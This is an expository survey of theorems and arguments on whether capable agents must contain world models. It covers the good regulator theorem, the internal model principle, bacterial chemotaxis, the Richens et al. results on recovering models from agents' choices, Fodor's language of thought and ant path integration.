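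In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the researcher John Wentworth objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly. A regulator that copies the state would then count as a model of it, even though it has inferred nothing. *Good regulator theorem* (2021) argues that the mapping *h*, a "model" built only from the best action in each state, differs little from what model-free reinforcement learning methods learn. This makes *h* a policy, and the theorem shows that the simplest optimal policy contains no randomness.

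Other readers had trouble working out what the theorem was. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper's non-standard notation and could not find clear statements of its assumptions and conclusion, so he published his own guess at the theorem's main idea. Thobani cites researchers in psychology and robotics who nonetheless treat the theorem as proof that a brain or a robot needs an internal model.

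Wentworth and Alfred Harwood both extended the theorem to regulators that observe only part of the system. Wentworth considered a regulator that receives an observation *X* and maximises expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by probability. He showed that the simplest such regulator acts the same way after any two observations that imply the same probabilities for *S*. It therefore behaves as if it worked out those probabilities and then discarded the observation.

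Harwood proved the same for minimum entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. This case is harder because the best action after one signal depends on the actions chosen after the others. Suppose a controller receives one of two equally likely signals, and after either one it can send the ball to compartment 1 or compartment 2 with certainty. If it chooses a different compartment after each signal, the outcome is certain once the signal is known, but the outcome as a whole has 1 bit of entropy. If it chooses the same compartment after both, the entropy is zero.

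Harwood stresses that these theorems are about behaviour. A regulator that acts *as if* it had calculated probabilities may have a quite different internal structure. One commenter on his post objected that a thermostat controls a room's temperature without modelling or learning anything, and asked for a practical example of a system the theorem applies to. Harwood replied that the theorem was a toy model and that he was interested in what it might reveal about agents. In other versions, Virgo and colleagues let an observer attribute beliefs to the regulator, and Giulio Ruffini replaces entropy with the lengths of programs.

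### What a limited memory has to keep

Wentworth then added a delay between learning about the system and finding out what to do. A London taxi driver, for example, learns the streets long before a customer names a destination. He can't keep only the facts needed for one journey, because he doesn't yet know which journey it will be.

In Wentworth's version, the regulator first receives data *X* about the system, but it can carry forward only a summary, the memory *M*. It then receives more data, *Y*, which determines the task, and chooses its action from *M* and *Y*. The result depends on four conditions:

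- The regulator chooses optimally, meaning that it gets the highest possible expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep what it learned in the first stage until it acts.
- Memory is costly, so the regulator stores the least information that still allows optimal choices.
- The possible tasks are varied enough. Whenever two observations support different probabilities for the system's state, at least one task has a different best response after each of them.

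Under these conditions, *M* contains exactly the information in *P*(*S* | *X*), the probability distribution over the system's states given the first data. The proof compares pairs of observations. If two observations give the same probabilities, the best response to every task is the same after both, so a memory that distinguished them would waste space. If they give different probabilities, some task requires different responses, so a memory that did not distinguish them would lead to a worse choice on that task.

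For example, suppose a controller sees where the ball lands in the tray, in a room with either red or blue walls. The lights then go out, and the controller has to put a cover over the half of the tray that holds the ball. Compartments 1 and 2 are on the left, and 2 and 3 are at the top. If the cover always fits the left or right half, the controller needs to remember only 1 bit. If it may get either that kind of cover or one that fits the top or bottom half, it needs 2 bits, enough to identify the compartment. The smallest sufficient memory leaves out the colour of the walls, because the controller never needs it.

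The fourth condition is very demanding when observations are uncertain. Suppose the controller only glimpses the ball, and the ball is 60% likely to be on the left after one kind of glimpse and 70% likely after another. The controller should cover the left half in both cases, so this task doesn't require it to remember the difference. It would need to remember if it also had to decide whether to take a bet that is worth taking only when the ball is more than 65% likely to be on the left. To make the memory store exact probabilities, the tasks would have to include something like a bet at every threshold that separates two possible estimates.

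A commenter on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* proposed a looser version for artificial neural networks. The commenter argued that a network's training tasks may never be varied enough to fully meet the theorem's condition, but that the network should still store information about the parts of the world those tasks make relevant. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully matching the network's parts to the theorem's variables.

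The repaired theorem gives stronger support than the original to the claim that an agent uses a model, because *M* is inside the regulator, which uses it to choose. However, Wentworth assumes that a separate memory exists and proves only what it contains. Another commenter added that we cannot read the probabilities from the memory alone. If the tray's controller stores the digits "10", for example, we can tell that they stand for compartment 3 only by seeing how the controller uses them.

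In the tray example, the memory is also only a record of where the ball is. It would hold predictive information if *S* included facts about how the environment works. A controller that had to remember which make of tray it faced would be storing what each lever does. The taxi driver's memory of the streets is predictive because it lets him work out where a turn will lead. He comes close to meeting the conditions, although his choices and memory are surely not optimal. A simple thermostat does not meet them because it acts on the temperature immediately, and neither does a bacterium that always climbs towards the same food, because it does not face varied tasks.

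### The internal model principle

Engineers reached a different result by studying controllers that remove an error completely. Bruce Francis and Wonham published an influential version of this result, the internal model principle, in 1976. Suppose the cold outside would leave a room 10 degrees below its target temperature, so that the disturbance *d* is 10. A proportional controller supplies heat in proportion to the remaining error *x*. If it warms the room by *Kx* degrees, the error satisfies *x* = *d* − *Kx*, and therefore

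*x* = *d*/(1 + *K*)

With *K* = 4, the error is 2 degrees and the heater supplies the other 8. The error cannot reach zero, because the heater would then switch off. A larger *K* reduces the error, to 0.1 degrees when *K* = 99. But a controller that reacts so strongly to small errors can make the temperature swing back and forth if the heat takes time to arrive.

An integrator removes the error by keeping a running total of past errors, which stops changing only when the error is zero. Suppose the controller warms the room by *u* degrees, where *u* starts at zero and grows at each step by half the current error. The error then falls from 10 degrees to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on towards zero, while *u* rises towards 10.

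This works even if the controller has the wrong information about the heater. If the heater loses a fifth of its power, *u* rises to 12.5 and the room still reaches its target. A controller that measured only the cold outside and supplied what should be 10 degrees of heat would leave the room 2 degrees too cold, and without feedback from the room it would never correct the mistake. Conant and Ashby's low opinion of error correction therefore needs a qualification, because although an integrator needs an error to get started, it can eventually cancel a constant disturbance completely without measuring its cause.

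Control theorists say that the integrator contains a model of the disturbance because the two follow the same rule. A constant disturbance keeps its value from one step to the next, *d*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ, and the integrator's running total also stays constant once the error is zero, *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ. If the outside temperature falls by one degree at every step, the rules no longer match, and the room stays 2 degrees too cold for as long as the fall continues. A second integrator removes this error by letting the controller's output grow steadily while the error stays at zero. A disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave requires a component that oscillates at the same frequency. In each case, the controller models only the pattern of the disturbance and does not need to represent the weather that causes it or the walls of the room.

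Wonham's 2018 version extends the principle beyond linear systems. It covers a controller, the thing it controls, and an outside source of disturbances or of a signal to track. The theorem assumes that:

- the whole system settles down so that the state of the source determines everything else;
- the error is then zero;
- outside events affect the controller only through the error, so the controller runs by itself once the error is zero;
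- the controller's sequence of states would in principle reveal which state the source started in.

Each state of the source therefore corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the source and controller change in step. If two source states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller, which now runs by itself, would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. That sequence would then not determine which state the source had started in, which contradicts the last assumption.

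A second result drops the assumption that the controller uses error feedback. If regulation stays perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the system's parameters, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. *The internal model principle*, Harwood's explanation of the theorem, interprets the last assumption as a choice to label two states of the environment as different only if the difference eventually affects the controller. When a reader suggested that the principle seems to assume its conclusion, Harwood largely agreed. He added that, according to Wonham and his co-authors, the assumptions hold naturally for real controllers that do their job.

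In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) question this argument because it assumes that the controller runs by itself once it is on target. A controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin doesn't meet this assumption, because it must keep reacting to the noise. They also point out that the "model" in the theorem is a mapping that a theorist draws between two systems, and need not correspond to any particular mechanism in the controller.

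### Adaptation in bacteria

Chemotaxis in *E. coli* is a biological test of the principle. When someone adds an attractive chemical evenly to the water, the cells tumble less for a while and then return to their usual rate, even though the chemical is still there. This adaptation keeps the cell sensitive to changes over a wide range of concentrations. Researchers earlier explained it with models in which the cell's chemical reaction rates have exactly the right values.

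Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that does not need exact values. The cell's receptors switch between an active state, which promotes tumbling, and an inactive one. Attractant makes them less active, and methyl groups make them more active. In the simplest version, one enzyme attaches methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, and another removes them only from active receptors. If *m* is the amount of methylation and *A* is the receptors' activity, then

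d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *bA*/(*k* + *A*)

where *b* is the fastest possible rate of removal and *k* is a constant of the removing enzyme. Methylation stops changing when *A* = *kr*/(*b* − *r*). The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so activity always returns to the same level. When extra attractant lowers the activity, removal slows down, methyl groups build up, and the activity recovers.

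Barkai and Leibler tested this idea in a more detailed simulation by randomly doubling or halving every parameter. More than 80% of the altered cells still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, although their adaptation times varied widely. Alon, Surette and colleagues then found the same pattern in living bacteria (*Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, 1999). When they varied the amounts of the cell's proteins, the tumbling rate after adaptation and the time to adapt changed a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not.

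Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's mechanism is an integrator. Methylation accumulates the difference between the receptors' activity and its resting level, much as *u* accumulates the error in the heated room. They argued that any cell needs some form of integral control for its adaptation to stay perfect when its parameters vary.

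The theorem applies only to perfect regulation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. A controller can get very close to its target without an integrator, as the heater with *K* = 99 shows. The evidence that *E. coli* has an integrator therefore comes more from its chemistry and the experiments than from the theorem.

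The principle also applies to the wrong goal, because the integrator keeps the receptors' activity steady, while the cell needs to reach food. As the cell swims up a gradient, the concentration keeps rising and methylation lags behind, just as the room's integrator lagged behind the steady fall in temperature. Activity therefore stays below its resting level, and the cell keeps swimming. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes this system as a differentiator, which responds to the rate of change, combined with a filter that smooths out rapid noise. A second integrator would give the cell a better model of a steadily rising concentration, but it would also cancel the signal that lengthens the cell's runs towards food.

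Navigation also depends on how the cell's own turns change what it senses next. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) notes that this feedback can keep the receptors away from their resting state while the cell swims. A theorem about how the receptors return to rest therefore cannot explain how the cell finds food.

### Is an integrator a model?

Thobani argues that the internal model principle, like Conant and Ashby's theorem, uses too weak a definition of "model". One of his examples is a bicycle's suspension on bumpy ground. The length of the spring corresponds to the height of the ground, and if the bumps die away in a regular pattern, the two change together. The suspension then meets the principle's conditions, but the spring tracks the ground only because the ground keeps pushing on it, so the spring could not be used to predict the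 bumps ahead.

We could exclude the spring by requiring the controller to keep matching its surroundings after they stop influencing it. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, so the rock's position records whether that wave was high or low. Radioactive decay inside the rock marks the passing of time. Together, the position and the decay correspond to the height of every later wave, so a theorist can group the rock's states to match the waves. But the rock doesn't use this match, and nobody could work out the waves' heights from the rock without an endless list of which states belong to which group. Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

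The integrator in the heated room does better on this test than the spring or the rock. Its running total directly sets the heating. If the thermometer failed and kept reporting zero error, the total would stay where it was and keep cancelling the cold until the weather changed. The total can also be wrong, as it is for a while after the weather changes. These are reasons to say that the integrator holds a very small model, which predicts that the disturbance will stay the same. There is a similar case for the bacterium's methylation level, since it reflects the recent concentration and affects how the cell responds to the next change.

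Neither of them is a world model in the fuller sense, which includes predicting the effects of the agent's own actions. The integrator changes the heating until the error disappears. Unlike Craik's animal, it cannot try out alternatives in advance, for example by comparing what would happen with the heater at half power and at full power.

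## Theorems that read a world model off a capable agent's choices

Most of the regulators in the previous theorems had one fixed job. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can take on many different goals, some of which involve a long series of steps. They prove that if such an agent does well enough at a varied set of goals, its choices determine the environment's transition function to within a known error. An observer who knows the goals and what the agent would do for each could write down a model that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't guarantee such a model, since even a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy it.

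### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always sees which state it is in. Given the same goal and history, it always takes the same action.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting simple ones in order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal depth. A goal can also include alternative sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot dealing with a broken machine succeeds if it either completes a fixed series of repairs or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

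The agent does not have to be perfect. The theorem measures regret, δ, as a proportion of the best achievable success. With a regret of 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least 90% of the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would deal with the machine 80% of the time, this one must do so at least 72% of the time. The theorem states that for each transition with true probability *p*, the agent's policy determines an estimate *p̂* with

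|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For example, suppose that running the heater for ten minutes warms a cold room with probability 0.7. If the agent's regret is 0.1 for goals up to depth 5, the estimate is within about 0.34 of that value, and within about 0.10 if regret stays at 0.1 up to depth 50. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because for a transition with probability 0.01, the error at depth 50 could be about 0.02, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible.

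The observer has to know the agent's goal. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. This theorem covers the remaining case, inferring a model from a policy and a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that behaviour cannot reveal both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour. For example, a device that switches on an unfamiliar machine in a cold room may have the goal of warming the room and a model in which the machine is a heater, or the goal of keeping the room cold and a model in which the machine is a cooler.

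The theorem also differs from older results about rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and desires, though those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues add that a model and a set of desires might fit even an agent that acts completely at random. Their theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

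### Ten tries with a heater

The proof works by offering the agent pairs of bets and seeing which it takes. In the heater example, the agent's first move commits it to one of two bets. It then has to run the heater in a cold room ten times, letting the room cool in between. Turning the heater on as the first move is a bet that the room will warm up *at most k* times out of ten, and leaving it off is a bet that the room will warm up *more than k* times.

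Each try has two sub-goals, running the heater in a cold room and getting the required result. The opening move adds one more, so *n* tries make a goal of depth 2*n* + 1, and ten tries make one of depth 21. There is no time limit, and the agent can always get back to a cold room eventually, so if it plays optimally after the opening move, its chance of success depends only on *p* and on which bet it chose.

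When *p* is 0.7, the chances are as follows:

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An optimal agent switches from "more than" to "at most" between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7. An observer who doesn't know *p* can infer from this switch that *p* is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the switch comes between *k* = 69 and *k* = 70, and the observer can narrow *p* to a range about 0.01 wide. The switch always comes at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from *np*.

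An agent with a regret of 0.1 may take the worse bet only if its chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. None of the pairs in the table is that close, so this agent switches in the same place. An agent with a regret of 0.5 could choose wrongly at *k* = 6 or *k* = 7, so its switch is a less precise guide. The general formula allows for such mistakes with a conservative error bound, which is about 0.15 at depth 21 and a regret of 0.1.

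Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal up to the stated depth.

### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Their agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The researchers then recovered the transition function using a simpler set of bets, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

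Agents with more experience gave more accurate models. On goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of training to 0.034 after 10,000. The researchers also measured the greatest goal depth each agent could handle without its average regret rising above 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. This matches the pattern in the theorem, although the theorem's guarantee did not apply because every agent failed some goals completely. Low average regret was still enough to recover an accurate model in this environment.

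However, each of these agents learned an explicit model from its random steps and planned with it. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure, but it does not show that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

The results also suggest that the procedure recovers what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. For the agents with the most training, the error hardly changed between depth 100 (0.032) and depth 600 (0.031). Asking deeper questions probably stopped helping because the remaining errors were in the agents' own models. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, even if that model is wrong, the procedure recovers that model to within the same error.

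In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing case by studying model-free agents, which store a value for each action and goal. Those values still depend on where the action leads. In a simple case, the value of an action is the average value of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. If a warm room is worth 10, a cold room is worth 5 and running the heater is worth 8.5, then the heater must warm the room with probability 0.7. With more states, the calculation needs values for more goals.

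Letcher and colleagues find that agents trained this way on many goals implicitly encode a unique and accurate model. They extracted one from an agent that controlled a simulated robot arm and had learned only to reach positions. They then trained a new policy entirely inside the extracted model, and it was close to optimal at goals about velocity. This is good evidence that model-free training can produce the information a planner needs, though the method uses the agent's stored values as well as its choices.

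### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1, the formula gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no other method could do better for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The theorem covers agents that are optimal at every goal of reaching some set of states at the next step. To warm a cold room, such an agent needs to know only that running the heater is at least as likely to work as leaving it off, so it would make the same choice whether the heater worked 70% of the time or 7%.

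Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices give no information about those probabilities.

An agent with a single long-term goal reveals more than this, but still very little. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much someone learns about an environment from being told the best policy for one known reward. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* policies that choose an action for each state. If each was equally likely to be the best beforehand, learning which one is best provides *n* log₂ *m* bits.

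For a thermostat with two states and two actions, that is 2 bits. For an environment as large as the one in the experiment, it is about 46 bits, or less than half a bit for each of the 100 state-action pairs, which is far too little to determine the transition probabilities. A narrow agent's choices therefore carry some information about its surroundings, as the argument from success implies, but not enough to make up a model of them.

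### Changed rooms and missed chances

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, earlier proved a theorem in which the environment varies instead of the goal. An agent that keeps its regret low after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what, and the model is exact if the agent is optimal.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose the state of a room includes its temperature and a thermometer reading, and the two change in the same step. An agent that knows the transition function knows that running the heater tends to produce a warm room and a high reading together. It can plan for any goal in this room without knowing whether the warmth raises the reading or the reading raises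 the warmth. The causal direction matters only if something changes, for example if someone puts the thermometer in hot tea.

Neither kind of success guarantees that the agent knows what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves this for the betting goals with an example that works like two versions of a machine with two buttons and a lamp. In both versions, the lamp lights half the time, whichever button the agent presses. In one, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, and the button makes no difference. In the other, the coin toss decides which button will work.

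Suppose the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights. In the first version, the lamp would also have lit if the agent had pressed the right button, but in the second it would not. The transition probabilities are the same in both versions, so an agent can place every bet correctly without being able to tell whether the right button would have lit the lamp.

### Random choices and hidden states

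An agent can hedge by tossing a coin to pick its bet. Exactly one bet in each pair wins once the ten tries are over, so the agent wins half the time without knowing anything about *p*, and its regret is never more than 0.5.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent can't keep its regret below 0.5 by hedging. It must favour the better bet when the difference between the two is large enough, and an observer can look for the *k* at which its preference changes. The possible error is larger than for an agent that never acts at random. With ten tries, a true probability of 0.7 and a regret of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.34 instead of 0.15.

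Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original theorem, bets on ten tries have to cover all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. His goals accept only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, much like those in the experiment. If the heater works 70% of the time, three successes in a row (0.34) are more likely than a single failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. An optimal agent's choices between these options would show that *p* lies between about 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't act at random, the error falls roughly as log *n*/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

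His third and stranger result is that the theorem still holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals are about the true states and have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually run the heater in a cold room ten times, whether or not it notices. No other strategy has a better chance of success, so the agent's only real decision is the opening bet.

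Cifuentes accepts that this agent only has to understand the arithmetic of which bet is more likely to win when it moves at random, and that it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals are about what the agent observes, because an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the underlying transitions when everything looks the same.

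Nayebi deals with hidden states by having the agent bet on whether it will make a certain observation after a given series of actions. Its regret needs to be low only on average, and it may randomize its choices.

The result is that an agent with low enough regret must have a memory that distinguishes histories calling for opposite, confident bets. Suppose a driver in thick fog reaches a junction that looks the same from the north and from the south, and has to bet on whether a left turn leads to the river. It does with probability 0.8 if the driver came from the north, and 0.2 if the driver came from the south. A driver whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases must bet the same way in both, and will be right half the time on average. The best possible driver would be right 80% of the time, so the forgetful driver's average regret, measured as a fraction of the best success rate, is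 0.375. Any driver with lower average regret must remember something about the route.

This says more about the agent itself than the original theorem does, but "memory" here means whatever from the agent's history is reflected in its choices. The proof doesn't show where the agent stores it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise derives what an agent's memory must hold from its response to known tasks, in environments where the agent has to work out a hidden factor from experience.

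An agent can bet correctly without remembering the exact odds, as in Wentworth's theorem about memory. Nayebi recovers the odds by having the agent choose between each bet and a series of lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an optimal agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. The heater example doesn't need lotteries because the agent can repeat the same try and the observer can vary *k*.

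### Models in pieces

Under the original theorem, the choices of an agent with any fixed regret bound below 1 reveal a world model as accurate as one likes, provided the bound holds for deep enough goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that a large class of imperfect agents cannot meet this condition. These are deterministic agents that respond only to the goal and the current state, and are not optimal. For any fixed bound below 1, there is a goal depth at which such an agent's regret exceeds it.

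The reason is that small failings multiply. Suppose the agent is 95% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve some goal. If it must achieve that goal three times in a row, returning to the starting point each time, its relative chance of success falls to 0.95³, or about 86%. That is a shortfall of about 14%, which exceeds a limit of 0.1. After 45 repetitions, its relative chance is below 10%. The original theorem still applies up to whatever depth the agent can manage, but an agent of this type cannot reach perfect accuracy through ever deeper goals.

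Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time instead. They ask the agent to choose between *exactly r* and *exactly r* + 1 successes in a series of tries, and certify the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability. For a certified transition with a probability of 0.7, ten tries and a regret of 0.1, their error bound is about 0.08, roughly half that of the original theorem. But part of this error comes from the regret and doesn't shrink with more tries.

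Researchers tested the idea in a simulated maze of 625 cells, with agents that planned using incomplete models. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, an agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops.

The method requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but cannot reveal an unknown one. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the uncertified transitions, because poor performance there could come from a wrong model or bad planning. They also prove that when an agent fails a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would succeed. An observer who assumed the agent was competent would recover the wrong model.

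### Are the goals just questions about odds?

The betting goals are unlike most things that people or animals try to do. The opening move only registers a bet and does not affect the heater. A critic could call the theorem circular, since it counts an agent as capable only if the agent answers questions about transition probabilities correctly, and then reads the probabilities off those answers. Cifuentes's wandering agent strengthens this objection, because the only skill it needs is choosing the right bet.

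The premise concerns only how often the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues argue that this is easier to defend than assuming a model from the start, because competence can be measured. They also expect many other sets of tasks to work, but leave identifying them to future research. Some ordinary decisions do depend on odds. For example, the maintenance robot has to weigh the chance that a repair will fail against the chance that no engineer is nearby.

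But a single decision like this shows only which option is more likely to succeed. To estimate a probability, the observer needs a graded series of decisions, like the bets for each value of *k*, and an agent may never face one in normal life. Nayebi accepts that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks, and that no theorem can prove it must make distinctions that its goals never test. So the theorem shows that *some* range of goals requires the information in a world model. It doesn't show whether the goals of a rat or a person are varied enough in the right way, which is an empirical question.

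The agent also has to bet before it has ever tried the heater. Someone who agrees with Brooks would let it try things first and respond to what happens. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals can face the same constraint, because an animal that might die on its first attempt cannot rely on learning from repeated ones. And an agent that practised before betting would still have to remember roughly how often the heater had worked, which would be an estimate of *p*. This reply is weaker for tasks that an agent can correct as it goes, such as following a wall out of a maze, because they never require it to commit to a forecast.

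Even where the theorem applies, the agent may not use the model that an observer recovers. For the heater and ten tries, it could use a short list that has "more than" for each *k* from 0 to 6 and "at most" for the rest. An observer could estimate *p* from the whole list, while the agent would only look up one entry at a time. Richens and colleagues concede that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they say they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* makes the same point about the earlier theorem on causal models.

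This concession limits another of their conclusions, that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Letcher and colleagues' agents learned by model-free methods and still encoded a model. The theorem rules out a broadly capable agent whose policy doesn't reflect how its environment works, however it was trained. Richens and colleagues think this removes a main reason for using model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model.

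Thermostats and food-seeking bacteria fall outside this theorem too, because they have too few goals. London taxi drivers are much better candidates, because they can reach almost any address, make several stops on the way if the customer asks, and choose between routes that might be blocked. Nobody has measured their regret on goals like these. They surely know some streets much better than others, so their choices would probably reveal an accurate model of some parts of London and a poor one of the rest.

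## The computationalist view and the case of the homing ant

The theorems about capable agents concern what an observer could learn from an agent's choices, but they don't establish whether the agent itself uses any of that information. Computationalists argue that many agents do. Their philosophical argument starts from what making a choice requires, and one of their main empirical examples is how the desert ant finds its way home.

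### Fodor's argument from choice

Jerry Fodor made the philosophical case for the computationalist view in *The Language of Thought* (1975), beginning with deliberate action. In his account, an agent believes that it is in a certain situation and has certain options. It predicts the likely consequences of each option, ranks the consequences by preference, and chooses based on the preferences and the probabilities.

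Suppose a taxi driver can take either the Strand or the Embankment. The Strand takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 30 if it is blocked, and he thinks there is a 40% chance that it is blocked, so its average time is 18 minutes. The Embankment always takes 15, so he chooses that. To decide this way, he needs something in his head that stands for two routes he is not yet on and for a blockage that may not exist. He also needs some process that gets from these to a decision.

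Fodor argued that any agent that fits this account must represent its options, their consequences and its preferences. Reaching a decision from these representations is computation, and computation needs a medium in which to express them. The medium can't be a spoken language such as English, because infants and animals also think. Fodor concluded that thinking takes place in an inner code, the "language of thought", whose symbols combine into larger ones much as words combine into sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a version in which inner sentences that serve as beliefs interact with desires to produce commands for action.

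This is an argument from the best available theories. Fodor thought in 1975 that the only plausible models of thinking were computational, and that psychologists who accepted those models should also accept the inner code the models relied on. The argument is therefore weaker if other models succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists two rival groups, those who model the mind as a network of simple connected units and those who think at least some mental representations are more like maps or images than sentences.

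The argument also applies only to agents that choose in the way Fodor described. A rat acting from habit, or a person who keeps one hand on the wall of a maze, may reach a goal without predicting the consequences of their actions.

### Why planets don't compute their orbits

One objection is that the argument makes computation too common. A planet's path satisfies Newton's equations, and an astronomer has to calculate to predict it. If conforming to a rule were enough for computation, the planet would be computing its own orbit. Fodor answered that a representation of the rule is one of the causes of an organism's behaviour, whereas no representation of the law of gravitation helps to move the planets.

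This answer seems to set too strict a condition for organisms and machines. A pocket calculator adds correctly because of how its circuits are wired, and the rules of addition need not be stated anywhere inside it. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted that the rules may be built in, but held that the system must still represent whatever it is reasoning about, as a calculator must represent the two numbers it adds. This weaker condition still excludes planets. The sun's pull on a planet depends on the actual distance between them, and no part of the planet represents that distance, so the planet cannot misjudge it.

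But very simple devices may also meet the weaker condition. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, its bend operates the switch, and a faulty strip can misrepresent the room's temperature. Fodor did not want to count such cases. In a 1986 paper, he denied that single-celled paramecia have mental representations, because they respond only to properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the brightness of light. People can also respond to properties that figure in no such law, such as a shirt's being crumpled. So even Fodor did not think that all goal-directed behaviour, in the broad sense, requires mental representation.

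### The ant's running sum

Randy Gallistel and Adam King argued from animal behaviour in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), using the desert ant's home vector as one example. The ant's foraging trips cover up to 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, yet it heads almost straight home without seeing the nest or retracing its path. It must therefore have kept a running sum of its movements.

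Suppose the ant is *x* metres east and *y* metres north of the nest. It then walks *d* metres at an angle *θ*, measured anticlockwise from east. Its new position is

*x′* = *x* + *d* cos *θ*

*y′* = *y* + *d* sin *θ*

The home vector is (−*x′*, −*y′*), which points from the ant to the nest. If the ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its position is (30, 40). The nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, 53 degrees south of west. If the ant then walks 10 metres west, its position becomes (20, 40), and the distance home falls to about 45 metres.

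Each update starts from the previous total, so something in the ant must hold the total between steps, change when the ant moves, and remain available to steer by. Gallistel and King inferred that the ant has a read/write memory like a computer's. *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition* (Nagle, Stevensen and Ball, 2021) explains that "read/write" here means that storage is separate from processing and reading returns the stored information unaltered. Gallistel and King also held that the memory is symbolic and addressable, so that an animal with many stored items can find the one it needs.

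A lookup table could not replace the running sum, because it would be far too big. If a trip has 100 segments and each can go in any of eight directions, the table would need 8¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The sum records only where the trip ended. There are about 31,000 one-metre squares within 100 metres of the nest, so 15 bits are enough to record which one the ant is in.

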